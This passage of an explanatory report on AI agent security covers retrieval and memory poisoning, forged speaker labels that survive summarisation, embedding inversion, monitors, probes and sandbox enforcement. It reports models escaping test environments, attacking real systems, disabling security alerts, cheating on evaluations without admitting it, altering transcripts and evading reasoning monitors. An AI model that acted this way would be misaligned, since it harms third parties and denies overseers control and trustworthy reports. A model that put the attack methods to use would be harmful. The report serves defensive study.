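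Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested how planted documents affect a search that combines word matching with vectors. They used 623 questions from two scientific and medical collections, SciFact and NFCorpus. A single planted document containing the question and some attack text reached the top ten results for every SciFact question and 88.9% of the NFCorpus ones. Five such documents, only 0.1% of the SciFact collection, reduced the share of questions with a relevant document in the top ten from 66.3% to 54.7%.

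An attacker doesn't need to know the exact question. When five documents each contained two randomly chosen words from a longer SciFact question, about a fifth of its significant words, at least one document reached the top ten results 39.5% of the time. With four words, the rate was 89.5%. A fraudster could easily guess that the owner will one day ask for the plumber's bank details.

Sung and colleagues measured what the search returned, but a planted passage can be returned and still fail to change the answer. The early attack PoisonedRAG changed the final answer more than 90% of the time with five planted texts per question, according to *TRIS* (2026). But Nie and colleagues found that when its documents were cut into small chunks, the best chunk kept a median of 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question, too little for the reranker to select it reliably. An attack they designed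 for chunking kept 81%, so chunking mainly stops attackers who haven't planned for it. The result also depends on the answering model. In experiments reported in *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), security agents rejected some planted write-ups even when the researchers put them directly in the context.

### Text recovered from stored embeddings

It may be possible to turn an embedding back into text, because an embedding has ample room for a sentence's wording as well as its meaning. An embedding from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small has 1,536 numbers, which take up 3,072 bytes at 16 bits each, while an 80-character sentence takes up about 80 bytes. Some companies store only the embeddings of sensitive documents, assuming that nobody can recover the text.

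Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, recovered text from embedding vectors with vec2text, a method from 2023. One model generates a first guess at the text from its vector. The attacker embeds the guess, and a second model compares the new vector with the target and revises the guess. The attacker repeats this correction up to five times. Training both models for OpenAI's embeddings took about two and a half days on five graphics cards.

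On texts of 60 to 80 characters, the method recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. For an embedding model from Mistral, the rates were 31.6% and 18.5%. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health questions easier, and the tests don't show how well the method works on whole emails or clinical records. The attacker needs the stored vectors and, as *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) notes, either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Anyone can buy access to a commercial embedding model, so the owner of a vector database should protect it as carefully as the documents.

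### Notes for later sessions

Usually, either the model saves notes to an agent's memory by calling a tool, or a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and extracts what seems worth keeping. In later sessions, the harness puts all the notes in the context, or only those that match the new request.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether a document could plant a false note about the user. They used 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and an attacker's goal, with documents from 15 kinds of source, such as news articles, legal filings and code. They measured separately whether systems built on six models saved the note, retrieved it in a new conversation without the original document, and acted on it.

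When the attack's goal involved an action and a separate program wrote the notes, the systems saved between 5.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 82.5% (DeepSeek V4-Pro) of the false notes. When a later task was related to a saved note, the system retrieved it at least 94% of the time, and the agent acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. Across all three stages (saving, retrieval and action), the attack succeeded 3% to 66% of the time on related tasks and at most 5% of the time on unrelated ones. Warnings in the system prompt helped, but unevenly. In the tests on conversational behaviour, an optimised warning cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false notes from 95% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the warning raised it to 64.6%.

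The design of the memory also affects how often an attack succeeds. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems by putting one hostile tool result into the first session of a series of office tasks. With attack text optimised for each system, GPT-5.6-Luna did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 30% to 71% of the series, depending on the memory system. Graphiti, the system with the lowest rate, saved the hostile text every time but retrieved it in only 31% of later tasks, because its search returns short extracted facts instead of the full record. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the attack affected fewer later tasks in every system than when the memory was almost empty, and none in Letta.

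Memory can also mislead an agent when there is no attacker. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two commercial memory products a tentative remark that a user called Alice had been promoted. Both always rewrote it as a statement that she was an administrator, while a store that kept the original words never did. Alice actually had only a viewer's rights. In a small set of constructed cases, five models controlling access granted 81% of requests when they read that she was an administrator, and between 0% and 40% when they read that she "probably" was. Keeping the tentative wording wouldn't stop an attacker who writes confidently, but giving the agent a reliable staff directory to check eliminated the wrong grants in Kwon's test.

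### How a summary loses track of who spoke

When a long session fills the context, the harness has a model summarise the conversation, then discards the original and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. Even without tampering, the summary can lose important instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. An owner's instruction not to delete anything may therefore disappear halfway through a long job. Extracting such constraints separately and keeping them in the context preserved most of them.

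Summarising can also make a stranger's text look like an instruction from the user. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined nine open-source coding agents. Five of them convert the conversation into a single block of plain text before summarising it, with a text label before each message naming the speaker. If a web page contains the user's label followed by an approval, the summarising model has no reliable way to tell that the user didn't write it. The model records the approval among the user's instructions, and the harness deletes the page that would show where it came from.

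This happened in 87% to 100% of trials with the five agents, and in none of 60 trials with the four that keep each message's role in a separate field. The harness recreates the forged role tag problem after the original message boundaries have been applied. The separate encoders described earlier can't prevent it, because these labels are ordinary text.

Agents then acted on the forged approval as readily as on a real one. With either kind of approval, all five test runs executed the attacker's command after a session of about 26,000 tokens, and two of five did after a session of about 263,000 tokens. These samples are small. In a live test of one product, the agent ran the command about half the time.

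Telling the summarising model to ignore injected instructions stopped only about 13% to 25% of the forgeries. Dabirsiaghi, of the security company Pixee, also tried checking every statement the summary attributes to the user against the user's actual messages, which the harness still has. This caught 77% of the forgeries and wrongly demoted 2% of legitimate statements. The better fix is to keep the roles in separate fields, or to alter any label that appears inside a message so that it can't pass for a real one.

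However, correct labels don't guarantee a correct summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies agents that write summaries containing rules nobody gave them.

### Skills from strangers

Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer more than a million skills for OpenClaw-style agents, some bundled with their own programs. In February 2026, VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills. These would make up less than one in a thousand, but that figure includes only detected skills, and a single popular malicious skill can reach many owners.

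A reviewer can read every line of a skill and still not know what the agent will do with it. Pirch and colleagues point out that the text of a skill usually can't be executed. It goes into the context, and the model decides at each step which tool to call. For "collect this month's receipts", one model might search the mailbox while another runs a shell command over the whole disk. The plumber's email could also change the choice, since it is part of the same context.

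Bundled programs are easier to analyse but can do more damage. Pirch and colleagues describe how a skill might replace a trusted tool with its own version, for example by changing where the system looks for programs. The model would still request the trusted tool, and a log that recorded only the tool's name would look normal. They recommend fixing the list of tools in advance and recording where each one came from. A skill with its own code can cause harm without misleading the model, unlike the tool poisoning attack, which used a tool description to mislead it.

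### What agents pass to each other

Companies increasingly divide large jobs among several agents. If one agent reads the plumber's email and reports to another, the second never sees the email and may mistake an injected request for the first agent's own advice. Chu warns that one compromised agent can compromise a whole network this way. Whether an injection spreads depends on how many agents receive each message and how often they follow the injected instruction. If each compromised agent writes to four others, and each recipient follows the instruction with probability 0.3, every compromised agent compromises 1.2 more on average, and the injection spreads until there are no new agents to reach. If the probability is 0.2, the average is 0.8 and the injection dies out.

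A shared memory can also carry an injection. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, up to 60 sessions used one memory to do office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each session started with a fresh context. In four of the five memory systems, an instruction planted for one kind of task also took effect in other kinds, though less often. With Letta, the instruction still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. The sessions ran one after another, so the test doesn't measure how fast an injection would spread among agents that write to each other.

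Teams of agents can do worse than single agents even when nobody attacks them. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the rest cost $500 each, which brought the average to at least $1,445. The experiment tested how much safety the agents would give up to save money.

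A team of one manager and eight programmers wrote a program that caught fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's program did. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6. The gap doesn't reliably widen as models become more capable. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

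Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. The gap averaged 24 points across the models, but shrank to 4 after a statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviours did much less to explain the gap on the news task.

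Group chats and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams' sepsis results up to those of single agents. On the news task, it brought teams close to single-agent results for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. Either part alone worked less consistently. The lead's authority also means that hostile text reaching the lead can affect every file, a risk these tests couldn't measure because they had no attacker.

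### Finding and undoing a poisoned entry

Suppose the owner discovers in December that an email from October planted a false account number in the assistant's memory. Deleting that note may not be enough. Yang and colleagues tested an optimised attack on the memory system A-MEM. In 63% of the later tasks where they found the hostile instruction, the agent had retrieved it at least partly from entries that A-MEM wrote or rewrote after the original entry.

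To find these entries, the harness would have to record the origin of each one: the message it came from, that message's author, and everything else in the context at the time of writing. Call this context $C(e)$ for an entry $e$. Starting from the hostile email $x$, a program can then collect every entry it might have influenced:

$$T_0=\{x\},\qquad T_{n+1}=T_n\cup\{e : C(e)\cap T_n\neq\varnothing\}$$

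If the email led to note A, the assistant read A while writing note B, and B was in the context when the harness wrote summary C, the program finds all three. It also finds a harmless note about the owner's holiday if the assistant wrote it in the same session as B. Over months, the set it finds could grow to include most of the memory. The system should therefore keep the original messages, so that it can rebuild the harmless notes from them, leaving out the hostile email, instead of losing those notes.

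The harness has to record each memory entry's origin when saving it. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a proof by Louck that no defence based on a text's content or lineage is sound once the agent's own summary has disguised where the text came from. The harness can also use the record to limit what an entry may authorise before anyone discovers a problem. In tests described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, rewriting a memory removed its source's limits in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

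Deletion has to include the entry's embedding, since an attacker might recover the text from it. Deletion can't undo an email or a payment that the assistant has already sent. If the harness also records which entries were in the context for each tool call, the owner can at least find the payments that may have gone to the false account.

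## What can be watched: inputs, activations, written reasoning and outputs

Security engineers distinguish detection from prevention because a log can show the owner which payment went to the false account but can't bring the money back. Prevention stops a harmful action whether or not anyone recognises it as harmful. For example, an assistant without a send tool can't email a bank statement. Detection means recognising an attack or failure from the evidence, and it helps only if a response follows in time. If the harness holds every email until a monitor approves it, detection can stop harm, but only harm the monitor recognises.

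AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines the monitorability of a system as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The architecture offers four places to look:

| Place | What is visible | Main cost | What removes the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Messages and files before the model reads them | An extra check on every request | Content in a form the check can't interpret |
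| Activations | The model's internal vectors | Access to the running model, and labelled examples | A provider that keeps the vectors private |
| Written reasoning | Steps the model writes before it answers or acts | A second model to read long texts | Training that penalises the text, or reasoning without text |
| Outputs | Answers and tool calls | Delay while the check runs | Harm that depends on facts outside the output |

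Alerts must also reach someone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent whose user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

### What an alert means

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. A million requests then include 100 attacks, of which the detector flags 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. The probability that an alert is a real attack is

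$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{0.99\times 0.0001}{0.99\times 0.0001+0.01\times 0.9999}\approx 0.0098,$$

or about one in 102. If the provider suspended an account at every alert, it would punish about a hundred honest customers for each attacker. If people reviewed the alerts at two minutes each, they would spend about 337 hours on every million requests. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

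Sending every flagged request to a second detector with the same error rates would also bring the share to about half, but only if the two detectors made mistakes independently. A programmer who asks about a log of past attacks, for example, would probably set off both by mistake.

Counting alerts per account works better against a persistent user. Someone who sends 20 attacks triggers about 20 alerts, while a typical honest customer triggers one alert per hundred requests. Counting does little against a stranger who emails the mail assistant, because the stranger has no account with the provider.

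### Classifiers before and after the model

To train a classifier, developers collect examples labelled harmful or harmless and adjust its weights until its predicted probabilities fit the labels. They then choose a threshold, the probability at which it raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. Instead of training a classifier, developers can give a general language model a written description of what to flag. Google uses both methods for Gemini 4 Argon, along with fixed text patterns and checks on activations and written reasoning, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi.

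An input classifier can stop an email before it enters the context, but it has to classify the email before the model has responded to it. It can also miss text in unusual spellings, invisible characters or pictures. An output classifier has more evidence because it receives the answer or tool call that the email led to. However, the provider must either hold back the answer during the check or stream it and risk stopping too late.

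### Nine defences against a persistent attacker

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared such checks with defences that rely on the model. They put three secrets, including an authentication token, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off. Another instance of the model wrote ten attacks per round and developed the most successful ones in the next round. In total, the team ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations. Each complete secret in an answer scored 0.3, and smaller fragments of the prompt scored less. The table gives the round in which an answer first scored at least 0.9:

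| Defence | Round of the serious leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Text patterns and a classifier on the input | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 |
| A stated priority for the system prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output check in ordinary code | None in 500 rounds |
| All defences combined | None in 500 rounds |
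| All defences except the output check | None in 500 rounds |

A short test would have been misleading, because with rules at both ends of the prompt, the worst leak in the first 25 rounds was a fragment scoring 0.05.

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. This is true of each such defence used alone. The combination without the output check also leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst answer scored 0.1, so none contained a complete secret.

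Deep and colleagues found no leaks in repeated tests of the output check. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the check blocked answers that contained pieces of the system prompt, and the scoring program counted only such answers as leaks. Both would miss a secret that the model had encoded or paraphrased, as the paper acknowledges. The team's company, Swept AI, sells security testing.

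The check still has the advantage that no argument in an attack can change the result of comparing two strings. It works for known secrets because the developer can list them in advance. A long random token almost never occurs in a legitimate answer, so an alert for one nearly always means a leak, even when attacks are rare.

Nobody can write such a list for harm in general. An email that sends the invoice to the wrong Dana contains no forbidden string, and a bank statement that is harmless in a message to the owner's accountant is harmful in one to a fraudster. A classifier has to judge such cases from meaning and circumstances, so false alarms return. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts. In the mail assistant, for example, the harness holds the mailbox password and the model never receives it.

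### Probes on internal vectors

A provider can also examine the activations, the internal vectors that the model computes as it processes each token. A linear probe turns one of these vectors, $h$, into a probability:

$$p=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$$

The vector $w$ is a direction in the model's internal space, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. Developers learn $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples and leave the model's own weights unchanged.

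Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates the idea with a model of three neurons whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) when it processes text about cats. Multiplying this direction by ten gives $w=(8,0,3.5)$. With $b=-5$, a new vector of (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) gets a 97% probability of being about cats, and one of (0.1, 0.9, 0) gets 1.5%. A security probe would use examples of attacks instead of cats. The role probes described earlier are also linear classifiers.

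Probes need very little computation because the model has already computed the vectors. For each token, a probe at Solar Open 2's width needs 4,096 multiplications, while the model uses 15 billion weights. Shallow Review's *Monitoring concepts* lists work by Cunningham and colleagues that reuses a model's representations to reduce the computation safety classifiers need.

At best, a probe detects only the property its training examples were chosen to illustrate, and sometimes it learns a different one. For example, if all the attacks in the examples are written in an urgent tone, the probe may learn to detect urgency. Fine-tuning the model can shift its internal vectors, so developers need to test the probe again afterwards. Customers of a closed model can't use probes unless the provider runs them.

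Even investigators may lack full access to a model. After OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts on site. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they couldn't query the main model involved, a research model, and that METR's report never mentions activations.

### Turning activations into text

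A newer tool can describe activations without a question chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy, $V$, turns an internal vector into a written description. The other, $R$, tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction:

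$$h\;\rightarrow\;V(h)\;\rightarrow\;R(V(h))\approx h$$

Anthropic's team used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model was given information that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model did not blackmail him or write that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned that possibility. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs more than 5% of the time that the model recognized a test without writing so. In most of them, the model wrote that it might be in a test near 0% of the time.

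Training rewards descriptions that let $R$ recover the vector, but does not directly reward accuracy. The descriptions could include false details, so the team checked its findings with other methods. The tool also takes far more computation to run than a probe, because a language model has to write each description.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that tools of this type were becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is a reasonable way to use them, because a false detail matters less when it prompts an investigation than when it determines whether an email is sent.

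### Why written reasoning can be read

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer or call a tool. This text is useful to a monitor because the model partly depends on writing it to solve hard problems. In a standard transformer, each layer works on the results of the layer below, so a model with 48 layers can carry out only about 48 dependent steps before it produces a token. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write an intermediate result into the context, where the next pass can use it.

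Models can reason through a few steps without writing them out. Redwood Research asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model had to work out that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon before writing its first word. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of questions with two such steps and 34% of those with three. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

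Google's tests of Gemini 4 Argon fit this account. According to thezvi's summary, the model's reasoning is readable by default, and the model can often defeat a monitor of that reasoning when it has a motive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks.

OpenAI's July incident suggests how useful written reasoning can be for monitoring. According to Henry, OpenAI said its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems. The monitor wasn't running at the time, so this is OpenAI's judgement in hindsight. The transcripts also needed protection. METR found that the agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

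Written reasoning is an incomplete record of what influenced an answer. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Some of these omissions may be less serious than they look, because later work by Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it.

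Invented justifications are less common on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found rates from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. But models also leave things out of their written reasoning in security tests. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, often without reasoning about it in writing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

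Giving a monitor the written reasoning can even make it miss more violations. In a simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations by GPT-6 Astra when it received only the record of actions, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning. OpenAI published neither the number of cases nor an explanation, and in other experiments reasoning helped monitors catch problems. A plausible explanation for a bad action may have led the monitor to classify the action as acceptable. A provider could guard against this by running a second monitor on the actions alone, but that would produce more false alarms.

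### Penalising the text

If a monitor finds misbehaviour in the reasoning, an obvious response is to train the model against it. Suppose the reward in reinforcement learning is

$$R=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda m,$$

where $m$ is 1 if the reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut and 0 otherwise. Say that a shortcut always earns the full task reward of 1, honest work earns 0.5 on average, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. A shortcut that the model discusses then earns 0.2, honest work 0.5, and a shortcut it doesn't mention 1. Training favours the unmentioned shortcut, because the penalty applies only to the text. A team that counted only the shortcuts discussed in the text would record this as an improvement.

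Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that its models' reasoning stays useful for monitoring, according to the safety report that thezvi quotes. It uses the monitors' alerts to find and fix faults in its training environments so that shortcuts stop working. This is slower than penalizing the model, but it removes the reward for a shortcut whether or not the model mentions it.

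The policy may not be enough to keep reasoning readable. thezvi suspects that indirect pressure also plays a part. Training that rewards only polished answers could plausibly affect the reasoning too, since the same weights produce both. In another Anthropic experiment, described by Exame, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often invented justifications instead of mentioning the hints. According to Lindsey, OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who track these properties at AISI, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many are weakening, some faster than they expected.

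### Reasoning without text

A different architecture could remove the text by feeding the model's final internal vector back in as the next input, instead of choosing a token after each pass. Developers have reason to want this because a token from Solar Open 2's vocabulary carries at most 17.6 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536. The model could also run long chains of steps without writing anything, so it would no longer have to put its intermediate results into words on hard problems.

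Leaving the reasoning out of the reward would not help with such a model, because there would be no written reasoning to preserve. Providers could still use probes and tools that translate activations, but would depend on these methods far more than Anthropic currently considers safe. A monitor could still see tool calls and check the recipient of each email, but it could no longer read, several steps earlier, that the assistant planned to send the owner's bank statement to a stranger.

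## Enforcing limits outside the model

Prevention, unlike detection, doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If the harness can send mail only to people in the owner's address book, that limit holds whatever the model has read, as long as the software enforcing it works correctly and covers every way of sending mail. Computer security has had a standard for this kind of software since the 1970s.

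### The reference monitor

The US Air Force of that time wanted people with different security clearances to run their own programs on one shared computer. Operating systems gave some protection against mistakes but almost none against a user who was trying to break in. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. It also checks the kind of access, so permission to read a file doesn't include permission to change it. The component that does this has to meet three conditions:

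- nobody can tamper with it;
- every access goes through it, including access by the operating system itself;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test it thoroughly.

In the mail assistant, the reference monitor would be a short program between the model's tool calls and the mailbox password. It would not be tamperproof if a skill could rewrite its settings, and it would not check every access if the agent could also reach the mail server through a shell command. A language model that checks tool calls does not qualify as a reference monitor, because nobody can verify what it will do on every input.

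Anderson pointed out that a reference monitor alone doesn't make a system secure, because it only enforces permissions someone else chose. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave a rule for choosing them, the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. To forward the invoice to Dana, the assistant has to find one message and send one email, but the mailbox password also lets it delete everything and write to anyone. A narrower permission could be what Saltzer and Schroeder call a capability, an unforgeable ticket for access to a particular object. The harness could issue a ticket for a single message to Dana's address and cancel it afterwards.

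### Treating the model as an untrusted user

Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent's harness should protect its resources from the model the way an operating system's kernel, its privileged core, protects a computer from its users. In their analogy, the model is the user, tools are the system calls that programs use to request services from the kernel, skills are programs, and the context is memory. A harness should stay secure even if hostile text takes over the model, just as an operating system has to stay secure even if a user falls for a phishing email.

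Hostile text can lead the model to produce any tool call, and nobody knows how to rule this out through training. But the model only produces text, so a tool call has no effect until the harness runs it, and ordinary software can check every call before that happens. The worst a hijacked model can do through its tools is therefore the worst sequence of calls the harness allows, even if every injection succeeds. This is compatible with Pant and colleagues' impossibility argument, which exempts decisions made by software outside the model.

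A kernel normally lets users do as they like with their own files and protects other people's, but the harness has to protect the owner from an assistant that works with the owner's files. If the harness gave the model all the owner's rights, a hijacked model could empty the mailbox without breaking a rule. The model therefore needs fewer rights than the person it works for.

One objection is that fixed rules lack the judgement people use agents for. Siu and colleagues give the example of a request to delete a file, which can be routine maintenance or sabotage. A fixed rule about that command must either block both or allow both. They say that telling the two apart can require the user's request, the agent's earlier actions, its memory, the state of the outside systems, and a record of who has logged in and what each party may access.

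This is a good objection to rules that examine only the action. But ordinary software can record and check much of the information on that list, such as who has logged in and which source a text came from. It is harder to check whether deleting the file serves the user's purpose, and there the model's judgement is useful. The harness can leave such decisions to the model wherever a wrong one would do little damage. Some judgement is still lost when a useful action and a harmful one need the same permission, and experiments can measure how much.

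### Sixteen attacks on four runtimes

Pirch and colleagues tested how well existing harnesses enforce such limits. They chose OpenClaw and three similar agents: IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite; Nanobot, whose core has fewer than 6,000 lines of code; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a container. Each ran on its own virtual machine, which the team reset to the same saved state before every test. A program monitoring the operating system recorded whether the forbidden event occurred, so the result didn't depend on what the agent reported.

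The attacker either sent the agent chat messages or got it to install a skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three tries. Some didn't apply to every agent, so the table gives successes out of the attacks that did:

| What the attacks targeted | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interface to tools | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
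| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent's code, settings and credentials | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network access and messages | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference in the third row. OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default, and all five of these attacks succeeded against it. The other three agents, with their sandboxes on, together stopped 13 of 15 attacks. None let the attacker overwrite the agent's code, read a secret from the program's environment or collect credentials from the user's home folder. The two failures came from small mistakes, which let an attacker change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's system prompt.

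Two attacks worked on all four agents. A user could obtain a secret that another user had told the agent, and could make the agent send a message to an outside account. Both attacks work inside a sandbox, because the agent needs its conversation records and messaging account for ordinary work. Preventing them would take separate storage for each user and a list of permitted recipients. The mail assistant has only one owner, so the unwanted message is the greater danger there.

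The totals also depend on the model. The main tests used an open Qwen model. With GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks still worked on OpenClaw and 6 of the 12 on IronClaw. The team didn't adapt the attacks to the new model, though an attacker probably would. With GPT-5.5, the attack that sends a message to an outside account failed in OpenClaw but succeeded in IronClaw, so a model's refusal in one harness is weak evidence that it will refuse in another.

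### A boundary that existed only in the prompt

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a limit was described to a model but not enforced. The company found them in 2026 by reviewing 141,006 test runs. They occurred during hacking exercises in which Claude models had to find a secret on a fictional company's machines. The prompt said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that built the exercises had left the connection open.

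Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

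In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed the prompt. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and revised this judgement. Mythos 5 had dismissed strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make this evidence clearer, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The false statement in the prompt had therefore failed to restrain the model and had also given it grounds for treating real systems as part of a simulation.

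Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Testing every route to the internet before the exercises began would have helped reveal the open connection. A monitor might not have been enough, because what a model writes can mislead a monitor but does not affect a blocked network connection. Anthropic later tried new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

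Enforced boundaries can fail too. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, which illustrates why Anderson wanted the enforcing component to be small enough to test thoroughly. Isolation also can't help when the task requires outside access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took unauthorised actions online. To prevent them, a harness would have had to restrict individual actions, for example by letting the model read public sites but write only to a few.

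Training can still reduce the damage when a boundary is weak. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That is a large improvement, but 3.1% is still about 56 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected a test, so its behaviour outside tests is harder to predict.

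### Labels that follow the data

A sandbox limits what the assistant can reach, but inside it the plumber's email and the owner's bank statement are simply two files. Information-flow control gives every piece of data a label and works out the label of anything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. The first, $i$, says whether the data is trusted or untrusted. The second, $R$, is the set of people who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

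$$(i_1,R_1)\sqcup(i_2,R_2)=(i_1\sqcup i_2,\;R_1\cap R_2),$$

where $i_1\sqcup i_2$ is untrusted if either part is. Suppose the bank statement is trusted and its readers are the owner and the accountant, while the plumber's email is untrusted and its readers are the owner and the plumber. A summary of both is then untrusted, and only the owner may read it.

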